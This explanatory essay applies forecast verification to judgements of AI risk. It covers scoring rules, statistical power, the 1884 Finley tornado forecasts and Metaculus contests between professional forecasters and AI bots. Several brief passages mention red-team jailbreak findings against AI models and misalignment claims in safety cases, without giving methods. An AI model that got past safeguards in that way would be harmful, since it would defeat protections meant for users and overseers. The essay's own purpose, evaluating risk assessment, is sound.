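# How many resolved cases it takes to tell a good risk judge from a lucky one

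## What makes a risk judgement good, and why can luck look the same?

People who build, test and study artificial intelligence (AI) regularly say how dangerous it is. A forecaster puts a probability on an AI disaster by some date, a testing team reports whether it managed to break a model's safeguards, and a developer argues that its new model is safe enough to release. Any person, team, institution or AI system that makes such a statement is a risk judge. Later events sometimes show who was right, and these results build up into a track record. Forecast verification, a field that grew out of arguments about weather forecasts in the 1880s, studies how much of a track record comes from skill, meaning a real ability to tell how likely bad outcomes are, and how much comes from luck.

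Suppose a judge calls forty AI systems safe and is right about thirty-nine of them, or 97.5%. Someone who knows nothing about AI and always answers "safe" would have been right about the same thirty-nine systems and wrong about the same one. Because the two records are identical, no statistical method can tell from them which person examined the systems.

The problem has a famous precedent. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in forecasting, usually twice a day, whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

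| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time, which takes no study of the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare.

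### Forecasts, red-team verdicts and safety cases

Some judgements of AI risk are much easier to score than others, and numerical forecasts are the easiest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. These are big disagreements, but the question will supply only one data point, possibly not until 2050, because the event will either happen or not.

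A red team tries to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and it usually reports either "we found a way" or "we did not". A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

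A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which quotes that definition, traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers now write similar documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains numbered claims such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Outsiders mostly contest such claims by argument. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. No accident had shown the finding to be wrong, and it is hard to say what would settle such a claim.

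A resolved case is a judgement whose outcome is known, so it can be scored. An event is a resolved case in which the bad outcome happened. The base rate is the share of comparable cases in which the event happens. It is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, for the imaginary AI systems and 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%, for Finley's tornadoes.

### Scoring a probability

Counting right and wrong answers wastes information when a judge can say "10%" or "40%" instead of "safe". Two formulas are standard for scoring probabilities. Write *p* for the stated probability of the event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then:

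- Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²
- log score = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

Lower is better in both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first to Brier in 1950 and the second to Good in 1952, and warn that some authors flip the signs so that higher is better. Here is a judge who assesses three systems, of which only the last fails:

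| System | Stated chance of failure | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | held | 0.1² = 0.01 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 |
| B | 30% | held | 0.3² = 0.09 | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 |
| C | 80% | failed | 0.2² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 = 0.223 |
| Average | | | 0.047 | 0.228 |

Someone who said 50% each time would have averaged a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693, so the judge looks very good. If system C had held, its Brier score would have been 0.64 and the judge's average would have been 0.247. The judge would have lost almost all of the lead over someone who always said 50%, even though the judge's reasoning was the same.

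Both scores are proper, which means that a judge gets the best *expected* score by stating exactly what they believe. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) gives the algebra for the Brier score. If the judge states a probability *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The judge cannot affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

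Stating the true probability gives the best expected Brier score, but not always the best actual score. Suppose a judge believes, correctly, that each of a series of systems has a 10% chance of failing. Stating 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, while stating 2%, perhaps to sound decisive, gives 0.0964, which is worse. But nine times out of ten the system holds, and then the 2% forecast scores 0.0004 against 0.01 for the 10% forecast. The 2% forecast does worse only when a system fails, scoring 0.96 against 0.81. Over ten independent systems there is a 35% chance that none fails, and in that case a judge who says 2% beats one who says 10% on every system.

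The two scores also treat errors differently. Under the Brier score, stating 2% or 18% when the truth is 10% adds the same expected penalty, since both are eight points off. Machete shows that the log score penalises errors toward certainty more than equal errors away from it. In this example, stating 2% adds more than three times the expected penalty of stating 18%. A judge who says 0% and then sees the event happen gets an infinitely bad log score, which seems harsh but is arguably appropriate in risk assessment. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores can rank two imperfect judges differently even with unlimited data, so anyone comparing judges should pick the score before seeing the results.

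### Calibration and discrimination

A judge can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the event should happen in about a fifth of the cases the judge gave 20%. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not.

In the earlier example, one of forty systems fails. Suppose the judge who always says "safe" gives each system a 0% chance of failure. A colleague who knows only the base rate gives each one 2.5%. An engineer who has looked at the systems gives 20% to five of them, including the one that fails, and 1% to the other thirty-five.

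| Judge | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always-"safe" judge, 0% each time | 0.0250 | infinite |
| Colleague, 2.5% each time | 0.0244 | 0.117 |
| Engineer, 20% for five and 1% for the rest | 0.0201 | 0.071 |

The colleague is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so nobody could use those answers to decide which system to keep off the market. The always-"safe" judge also has no discrimination and is slightly miscalibrated. Only the engineer gave any information about particular systems. The log scores also give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under one judge's probabilities than under another's. Here they are about six times more probable under the engineer's than under the colleague's. This favours the engineer, but it depends on one failure. If one of the other thirty-five systems had failed instead,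 the engineer's average Brier score would have been 0.0296, the worst of the three.

Calibration and discrimination both enter the Brier score, and a decomposition that MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out pulls them apart. Group the *N* cases by stated probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ cases, a stated probability *q*ₖ and an observed share of events *f*ₖ, while *f* is the share of events overall. Then:

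average Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²

The first term is the score of someone who always states the overall frequency. The subtracted term is the credit for discrimination, and the last term is the penalty for poor calibration.

Finley's forecasts show why the separation is useful. If "tornado" is read as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, the formula gives 0.0179 − 0.0025 + 0.0186 = 0.0339, much worse than the 0.0182 of someone who always says "no tornado". But Finley did discriminate between the two outcomes, since tornadoes followed 28% of the warnings and under 1% of the all-clears. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure of this in 1884. It takes the share of tornadoes for which Finley had given a warning (55%) and subtracts the share of quiet occasions on which Finley had warned anyway (2.6%). The result is 0.523 by Murphy's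 account, while someone who always gives the same answer gets zero.

Finley scored badly because his forecasts were poorly calibrated, but the scoring was partly to blame. It treated them as a flat yes or no, when they only described conditions as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes. Had Finley attached the right numbers, 28% to the warnings and 0.9% to the rest, his average Brier score would have been 0.0153, better than that of the always-"no" forecaster. Nobody could have known those exact figures in advance, so this comparison favors Finley a little. AI evaluators who state risks in words are in a similar position. When METR (2026) thinks it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development, a scorer who reads that as 0% and one who reads it as 20% will end up with different records for the same judge.

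AISI's jailbreak results raise the same problem as the always-"safe" judge, with the opposite verdict. A red team that reports a break every time may be right every time, but its verdicts alone don't separate strong systems from weak ones. Discrimination depends on details such as how much effort each break took. AISI reports that finding biological-misuse jailbreaks took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

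A forecast can also score well without being useful. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use. It also points out that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event can be justified, despite the false alarms, when missing the event would do great harm. People who commission risk judgements may reasonably want this, but they should expect a worse Brier score and not mistake it for a lack of skill.

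### How luck hides skill

Coin flips show how much luck a record can contain. Suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 60% of the time, and a tester must flip it to find out which. In 100 flips a fair coin gives 50 heads on average, but a typical run misses that by about 5. This typical miss, 5 percentage points here, is called the standard error. It shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so four times as many flips only halve it.

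The tester needs a rule, such as calling a coin loaded if it lands heads at least 59 times in 100 flips. A fair coin does this in 4.4% of runs, which is the rule's false-positive rate, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A loaded coin does it in 62% of runs, which is the test's power, the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. The tester will therefore miss a loaded coin more than a third of the time.

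| Flips | Standard error | Heads needed to call it loaded | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 8 | 5.5% | 17% |
| 100 | 5 points | 59 | 4.4% | 62% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 217 | about 5% | 99% |

With ten flips, the tester will fail to detect the loaded coin five times out of six. Finding no difference between two risk judges on ten resolved cases is similarly weak evidence that they are equally good.

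Suppose two judges forecast a series of events that each have a true probability of 50%. One says 50% and scores 0.25 every time. The other says 60% and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, which puts them 0.09 ahead or 0.11 behind. The worse judge loses by an average of 0.01 per case, but the difference on a single case is typically about 0.1 in either direction, ten times as large. MacKay calculates that after 100 questions, a forecaster who is off by ten points in this way still has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true odds. After 400 questions, the chance is 2%.

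Telling two judges apart therefore depends on the size of the skill gap (0.01 in this example), the noise per case (0.1) and the number of independent cases. The noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so a gap half as large takes four times as many cases to detect.

Part of the noise is avoidable. If two judges answer different questions, one may have drawn the easier set. A paired comparison removes that problem by scoring both on the same cases and analysing the difference case by case. Even then, a convincing margin is wider than most people would guess. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and MacKay won the first, over the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, by 0.002 in average Brier score. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before one can be nearly certain that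 they are also the best forecaster. That victory and a later narrow one were both judged to be probably luck. The top 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked with confidence only to within three to five places either way.

AI systems are often related to one another, whereas football matches are more or less separate. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have different names and safeguards, but Anthropic states that they share identical model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Because of this, a judge who called both models safe will probably be wrong about both if the weights contain a dangerous flaw, and right about both if they don't. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the dependent ones at hand. For forty systems that descend from a few common ancestors, it could be much closer to five than to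 forty.

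## How many cases does it take when outcomes are close to even?

The number of cases needed is simplest to work out when the resolved cases are independent and the bad outcome is about as likely as not, because it then takes only a few lines of algebra. Many forecasting questions meet these conditions, though AI risks rarely do.

### The arithmetic of a paired comparison

Let π be the true probability of the event, and suppose one judge states it exactly. A second judge states π + *d*, so *d* is the size of the error. On a single case, the second judge's Brier score minus the first's is

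*D* = (π + *d* − *y*)² − (π − *y*)² = *d*² + 2*d*(π − *y*)

A positive *D* favours the accurate judge. The outcome *y* is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so it averages π and the last term averages zero. Only that term varies from case to case, and the variance of *y* is π(1 − π). Therefore:

- mean of *D* = *d*²
- variance of *D* = 4*d*²π(1 − π)

At π = 0.5 the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is *d*. A ten-point error therefore gives a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example of judges who say 50% and 60%. If the second judge's error is half as large, the standard deviation halves but the mean falls to a quarter, so small differences in skill take many more cases to detect.

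After *n* cases the average of *D* has a standard error of 2*d*√(π(1 − π)/*n*). A one-sided 5% test declares the accurate judge better when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which happens 5% of the time if the two are equally good. Call that threshold *z*α. For 80% power the true mean has to sit a further 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, and this is *z*β. Setting *d*² equal to (*z*α + *z*β) standard errors and solving for *n* gives

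*n* ≈ 4(*z*α + *z*β)²π(1 − π)/*d*²

At π = 0.5 this comes to about 6.18/*d*².

| Second judge's error | Average Brier gap | Cases needed for 80% power | Power with 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,470 | 9% |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 620 | 16% |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 155 | 35% |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 69 | 60% |
| 40 points | 0.16 | 39 | 81% |

With forty cases, a test has 80% power only if the judge's error is about 39 points or more, such as giving an 89% chance to events that happen half the time. Differences between competent judges are probably much smaller, so forty cases will usually be too few to detect them.

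The number of cases needed changes little when outcomes are only roughly even. For probabilities between 30% and 70%, the formula gives at most 16% fewer cases than at 50%. Rare events need separate treatment because a ten-point error can be several times the event's probability.

With 100 cases, the paired test has only 26% power to separate two judges who say 50% and 60%, while 100 flips gave 62% power for the loaded coin. The coin tester had more power because they knew beforehand that the coin was either fair or loaded to 60%, whereas the paired test doesn't assume that either judge is right. If the event really happened 55% of the time, the two judges would have equal expected Brier scores, so the test has to show that the true frequency is below 55%. That threshold is only half as far from 50% as 60% is, and halving the distance quadruples the number of cases needed.

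In practice, neither judge is likely to be perfect. Suppose one is typically off by 10 points and the other by 20, in unrelated directions. The mean gap is then 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, and both judges' errors add to the noise. At even odds, the number of cases needed rises from 155 to about 340.

### Why both judges need the same questions

All of this assumes that the two judges assess the same cases. Suppose the true probability is 30% for half the questions and 70% for the rest. A perfectly accurate judge scores 0.09 on a question when the likelier outcome happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, a difference that has nothing to do with skill. If a second judge answers the same question, an unlikely outcome affects both scores, and most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

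With separate questions there is nothing to cancel. For a second judge who is off by ten points in a random direction, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.092 with shared questions and 0.275 with separate ones. Three times the noise means nine times the cases. About 520 shared questions would be enough for 80% power, against some 4,700 for *each* judge if they answer different ones. (If every true probability were exactly 50%, pairing would save nothing, because the accurate judge would score 0.25 every time. Real question sets aren't like that.)

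Differences in difficulty can also outweigh a real change in skill. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI bots. On its scoring scale, a perfect forecaster would expect to score 0 if every question were a coin flip and 100 if every answer were certain. Its top bot team scored 62 in the third quarter of 2024 and 29 in the fourth, but Metaculus had deliberately asked more uncertain questions and believes that the bots had improved in the meantime.

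### A simulated contest against a perfect forecaster

Nikos Bosse of Metaculus tested such comparisons by simulation, where the true probabilities are known. He ran 1,000 rounds of 1,000 questions each. In every round, a computer drew each question's true probability uniformly from between 0 and 1, then resolved the question at random according to that probability. One forecaster always gave the true probability. The other four gave it with random errors, which were larger for each successive forecaster. Bosse then used a paired test on the log scores to check whether each of the four differed significantly from the perfect forecaster.

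Bosse added the errors to the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of to the probability. A five-point change in probability changes the odds much more near certainty than near 50%. Going from 50% to 55% takes the odds from 1:1 to 11:9, while going from 94.5% to 99.5% takes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. The noise level, which is the standard deviation of the errors in log odds, was set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. At a noise level of 0.5, a forecaster's probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

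With 100 questions, which Bosse considers a lot for a typical tournament, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. Winning is easier than winning by a significant margin, but luck still had a large effect on who won. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of rounds, and the forecaster with half as much noise did so in about 24%. Bosse considers a win weak evidence of skill, because someone has to come first even when two forecasters are equally good.

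These results match an approximate calculation. If true probabilities are spread evenly and the noise level is σ, the average log-score penalty is roughly σ²/12 and the typical swing per question is roughly σ/√6. Over 50 questions, these formulas imply upsets 7% of the time at σ = 1 and 24% at σ = 0.5. Detecting the σ = 0.5 forecaster with 80% power, under the same one-sided test as before, would take about 600 questions, close to the 620 needed for a ten-point error at even odds.

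Bosse's contest was also more idealized than any real one, because the questions were designed to be independent and one contestant was perfect. Bosse points out that correlated questions would raise the number of cases needed even further.

### Professional forecasters against AI bots

Metaculus has run the same kind of comparison with real questions since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. It picks ten professional forecasters for their records on the platform, and they compete against the best AI bots. The bots qualify on a separate set of questions, so a lucky run on the questions both teams forecast can't get a bot onto the team. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

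The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the bots gave to what happened divided by the probability that the professionals gave to it. It is therefore a paired difference in log scores, multiplied by 100. Zero means equal accuracy and negative numbers favour the professionals. Here are the first five contests:

| Season | Shared questions | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
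|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good. A one-sided p-value counts only gaps in the professionals' favour, so it must be doubled for comparison with two-sided ones. The confidence interval is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −0.26 in the sixth contest, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Those two figures imply an interval of roughly −6.5 to 6.

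Metaculus likens a score of −8.9 to randomly saying 30% or 70% about coin flips when a perfect forecaster says 50%, which is an error of 20 percentage points. By the same conversion, the Q2 2025 score of −20.03 corresponds to an error of about 29 points, and the Spring 2026 score of −1.25 corresponds to about 8.

The professionals beat the bots in the first season, covered in Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, and the result narrowly passed the usual 5% significance threshold. They also won the second season, but that result did not pass. Little had changed between the two seasons, and the intervals overlap almost completely. In the third season, Wilson and Bash had enough questions to show that the professionals were better, but not enough to tell whether the bots were gaining or losing ground. The same was true for Metaculus after the fourth season, and the true score could have been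 about −15 all along.

Between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 the bots' score rose by almost 19 points, about four times the standard error of the change. That is far too large to be luck, though some of it could come from the questions or from changes in the professional team, since the seasons are not paired with each other. The further rise of one point by Summer 2026 could easily be luck. Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784.

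The Spring 2026 interval is also less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the two contests had almost the same number of questions. The typical swing on a single question, calculated from the intervals, fell from about 42 points to about 18. This is expected from the algebra of the Brier score, because the noise in a paired comparison is proportional to the distance between the two forecasts, and the bots' forecasts moved closer to the professionals'.

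That doesn't make close contests easier to decide, because the gap shrinks faster than the noise. With the gap and noise of Q2 2025, about 27 questions would have given 80% power. With those of Spring 2026, it would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen contests the size of that one. To confirm a gap as small as the one in Summer 2026, Metaculus would need roughly 900 times as many questions as it used that season.

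### What a single question can do

One question from Q4 2024 shows how this noise arises. Metaculus asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The professionals knew that it was worth about $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance. The bot used an incorrect figure of $1.2 trillion and gave it a 3% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot's mistake gained it 124 points. Averaged over 96 questions, that is about 1.3 points per question, as much as the gap between the teams in Spring 2026.

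Counting wins instead of averaging scores gets around such swings, but it leaves out how large each win was. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in Spring 2026. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split that lopsided would come up less than 1% of the time, so a simple count would make the professionals clear winners. They finished only slightly ahead on points because the bots' wins tended to be larger.

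The average is the better guide here because a count of wins isn't a proper score and would usually favour the earlier judge who said 2% instead of 10%. The count may still be a hint that the professionals have an edge on ordinary questions, but anyone who wants to test that should say so before the next contest, because choosing between two tests after seeing their results makes it easier to mistake luck for skill.

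Ranking individuals is even harder. In Spring 2026, the top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points on Metaculus' peer score, which compares a forecaster with the rest of the field. Even with 297 scored questions, their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot that spring, but only four did in the summer. Metaculus warns against relying on such rankings, because comparing more individuals makes it more likely that luck has put someone in the wrong place.

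In the same tournament, Metaculus ran eight AI models in two versions each, one of which did more reasoning before it answered, and that version won all eight times. If the versions were equally good and the results were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But Metaculus notes that the eight results are not fully independent. All sixteen bots answered the same questions, so a few odd outcomes could have favoured several of the winners at once.

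### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A p-value of 0.935 means that if the bots and the professionals were equally good, 93.5% of such contests would produce a gap larger than 0.26 points. It is easy to misread as a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. The data fit equality very well, but they also fit a five-point lead for either side.

A lack of significance can also come from a lack of data. One reader of Metaculus' Q4 2024 report admitted skimming the main result, that the professionals were better "but not with statistical significance", and concluding that bots were almost as good. After rereading it, the reader pointed out that a study with a single question could have reported the same thing. Metaculus conceded that its headline saying the bots were closing the gap was a bit dramatic. Its Spring 2026 report warns readers not to confuse the result with a tie.

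Other writers have been less careful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) declared humans and AIs to be in "a statistical dead heat" after a tournament of about fifty questions, in which humans came first and second and an AI third. Fifty questions are too few to establish that. In Bosse's simulation, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about a quarter of fifty-question contests. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a finding that AI agents have probably reached "parity" with skilled humans on the ForecastBench benchmark, where parity means "statistically indistinguishable". In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, without that qualification, that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

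That may well be true. The bots have improved a lot, and nothing in the FutureEval results contradicts it. But failing to find a difference can't establish it, and there is a standard method that can.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the judges differ by an amount that matters, rather than the usual assumption that they don't differ, and checks whether the data rule this out. Before seeing any results, the analyst chooses a margin, which is the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gap at least that large in favour of the first judge, and the other does the same for the second. If both succeed at the 5% level, the analyst concludes that the judges are equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within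 the margin.

For Spring 2026 the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. The two teams were therefore equivalent within a margin of five points, but not within four. For Summer 2026 it runs from roughly −5.5 to 5, so even a margin of five fails. The summer contest had the closer score and yet it is the weaker evidence of equality, because its result was less precise. (Metaculus set no such margin in advance, so these are illustrations and not proper tests.)

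Whether five points is a small gap is a matter of judgement. On coin-flip questions it is what a forecaster would lose to a perfect rival by being off by about 15 points each time, which seems like a lot. A ten-point error costs about two points, so two might be a more reasonable margin. If the teams really are equally good and the noise stays at its Spring 2026 level, establishing equivalence with 80% power takes this many shared questions:

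| Margin | Similar error on coin-flip questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 percentage points | about 115 |
| 2 points | 10 percentage points | about 700 |
| 1 point | 7 percentage points | about 2,800 |

Someone who only wants to know whether cheap bots can replace expensive professionals needs just the half of the test that rules out the bots being worse by more than the margin, since it wouldn't matter if they were better. With a margin of two points, that lowers the requirement from about 700 questions to about 510, still five times as many as Metaculus asked both teams in Spring 2026.

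## How many cases does it take when bad outcomes are rare?

A careful judge of a 1% risk is more likely to put it at 2% or 0.5% than at 11%, and errors that small take thousands of cases to detect. Few people make ten-point errors about rare events, but a judge who did would stand out within about 80 cases. When an event happens half the time, detecting a ten-point error takes about 620 cases.

### Why events matter more than cases

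The formula for even odds still applies, but for rare events it helps to express the error as a multiple of the true rate. Suppose the true rate is π and the second judge always states *r*π, so that *r* is 2 for a judge who states double the true rate and 0.5 for one who states half. The error *d* is then (*r* − 1)π. With the same one-sided 5% test and 80% power as before, the formula becomes

*n*π ≈ 24.7(1 − π)/(*r* − 1)²

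The left-hand side is the expected number of events in *n* cases. When the event is rare, 1 − π on the right is almost exactly 1, so the base rate has little effect on that side. The required number of events therefore depends almost entirely on how wrong the judge is.

| Base rate | Cases to expose a judge who states double | Expected events | Cases to expose a judge who states half | Expected events |
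|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 | 22 | 890 | 89 |
| 1% | 2,450 | 24 | 9,800 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 24,700 | 25 | 98,800 | 99 |

It takes about 25 events to detect that someone is stating double the true rate, and about 100 to detect that someone is stating half of it. The second figure is four times the first because π/2 is half as far from π as 2π is, and halving the distance quadruples the number of events needed. This is unfortunate for safety work, where understating a risk is usually more dangerous than overstating it.

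With a base rate of 2.5%, we would expect one failure among the forty AI systems from the earlier example. It would take about 960 such systems to show that a judge who says 5% is wrong. Finley's tornado experiment had far more cases, 2,803, of which 51 were tornadoes. That is more than enough to catch someone who states double the base rate, but it gives only a 56% chance of catching someone who states half.

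Dividing the same history into more cases doesn't help. If a judge gives a probability of a serious AI incident for every day instead of every year, there will be 365 times as many resolved cases, but the number of incidents stays the same, so the statistical power does too.

### How the log score changes the numbers

If two judges each state a single rate for every case, the number of events decides which of them scores better. Under the Brier score, they tie if events occur at a rate halfway between the two stated rates, as with the judges who said 50% and 60%. For judges who say 1% and 2%, this break-even rate is 1.5%.

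Under the log score, two judges who state rates of 1% and 2% break even when the event happens about 1.44% of the time. Each time it happens, the judge who stated 2% gains the logarithm of the ratio between the rates, which is ln 2 or 0.69. Each time it doesn't happen, the other judge gains roughly the difference between the rates, or 0.01. In general, if the stated rates are π and *r*π, the break-even rate is about π(*r* − 1)/ln *r*, which is always below their midpoint.

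Let *g* be the gap between the true rate and the break-even rate, divided by the true rate. The number of events needed is then about 6.18/*g*², whichever score is used.

| Second judge states | Brier break-even (true rate = 1) | Events needed | Log break-even (true rate = 1) | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the true rate | 1.5 | 25 | 1.44 | 32 |
| Half the true rate | 0.75 | 99 | 0.72 | 80 |
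| A tenth of the true rate | 0.55 | 31 | 0.39 | 17 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 1.6 |

Switching to the log score lowers the break-even rate in every row. If the second judge overstates the risk, this brings it closer to the truth and makes the error harder to detect. If the second judge understates the risk, it moves further from the truth and the error becomes easier to detect. The log score doesn't find any extra information in the data, since both scores only compare a count of events with a threshold. (If one of the two stated rates is known to be right, a likelihood ratio can choose between them with fewer events.)

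The last row needs a separate calculation because, under the log score, a single event is enough to expose a judge who says 0%. With 1.6 expected events, there is an 80% chance of at least one. Under the Brier score, it takes 25 events to expose the same judge, as many as for one who says double the true rate.

The numbers change a little when judges give different probabilities to different cases. The engineer from earlier gave a 20% chance of failure to an eighth of the systems and 1% to the rest. If those probabilities are exactly right, the base rate is about 3.4%. Showing that the engineer is better than a colleague who says 3.4% every time would take about 31 failures (roughly 920 cases) under the Brier score, but only about 15 failures (roughly 450 cases) under the log score.

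### Is the Brier score unsuitable for rare events?

Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and one forecaster says 0 while another says 1 in 400. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, points out that the forecaster who says 0 gets the better expected Brier score, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Saying 0 beats every forecast of more than double the true probability. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because the first forecaster called a possible event impossible, while the second made a reasonable attempt at estimating a small probability. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with one based on the likelihood, which amounts to the log score.

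Jewson admits that this is an appeal to intuition, not a proof. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, take a more moderate view. They think the log score may be the right choice if people will use the forecasts to raise alarms, since overconfidence could then lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit situations where overconfidence is less dangerous. They also warn that a few observations with very low stated probabilities can dominate likelihood-based comparisons.

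*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says the log score makes sense for someone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. People who judge catastrophic risks usually care about that difference. Suppose one judge puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores will be nearly identical, at 0.998 and 0.999998, but their log scores will be 6.9 and 13.8. The log score therefore seems the better default for AI risks, provided that judges know in advance that it will be used and never say 0% unless they mean it.

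Neither score solves the problem when forecasters predict how bad an outcome will be, such as how many people an accident will kill. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) explains that every proper score fails to separate the true distribution from some forecasts that get the most extreme outcomes wrong.

### When there are too few events for the formula

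*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) uses power calculations to show that several common proper scores can miss serious forecasting errors when the sample is small. When events are rare, the power calculation itself can also be wrong.

The formula assumes the average score difference follows a symmetric normal curve, but counts of rare events are lopsided because they can't fall below zero and occasionally run high. It also uses the noise at the true rate, while a careful test must allow for the noise at the break-even rate. Counts are noisier at higher rates, so the formula underestimates how many events it takes to expose a judge who overstates a risk and overestimates how many it takes for one who understates it. With exact binomial probabilities, the Brier requirement rises from 25 events to about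 33 for a judge who states double the true risk, and falls from 100 to about 85 for one who states half.

Those corrections are modest, but the formula can be very inaccurate when there are only a handful of events. For the judge who says 11% when the truth is 1%, it gives 25 cases, while the exact answer is 78. At a 1% rate, the expected number of events in 25 cases is only 0.25.

### What seismologists found

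Earthquake forecasters have dealt with this problem for years. They typically divide a region into small cells and forecast the probability that each cell will have at least one earthquake above a certain size in a certain period. Nearly all the cells have no such earthquake.

Serafini and colleagues studied a simplified contest with 10,000 such cells. One forecast gave every cell a 0.001 probability of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. About ten cells would have an earthquake if the first forecast were right, and about three if the second were. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the expected score difference. If the interval excluded zero, they preferred the forecast with the better score, and otherwise they expressed no preference.

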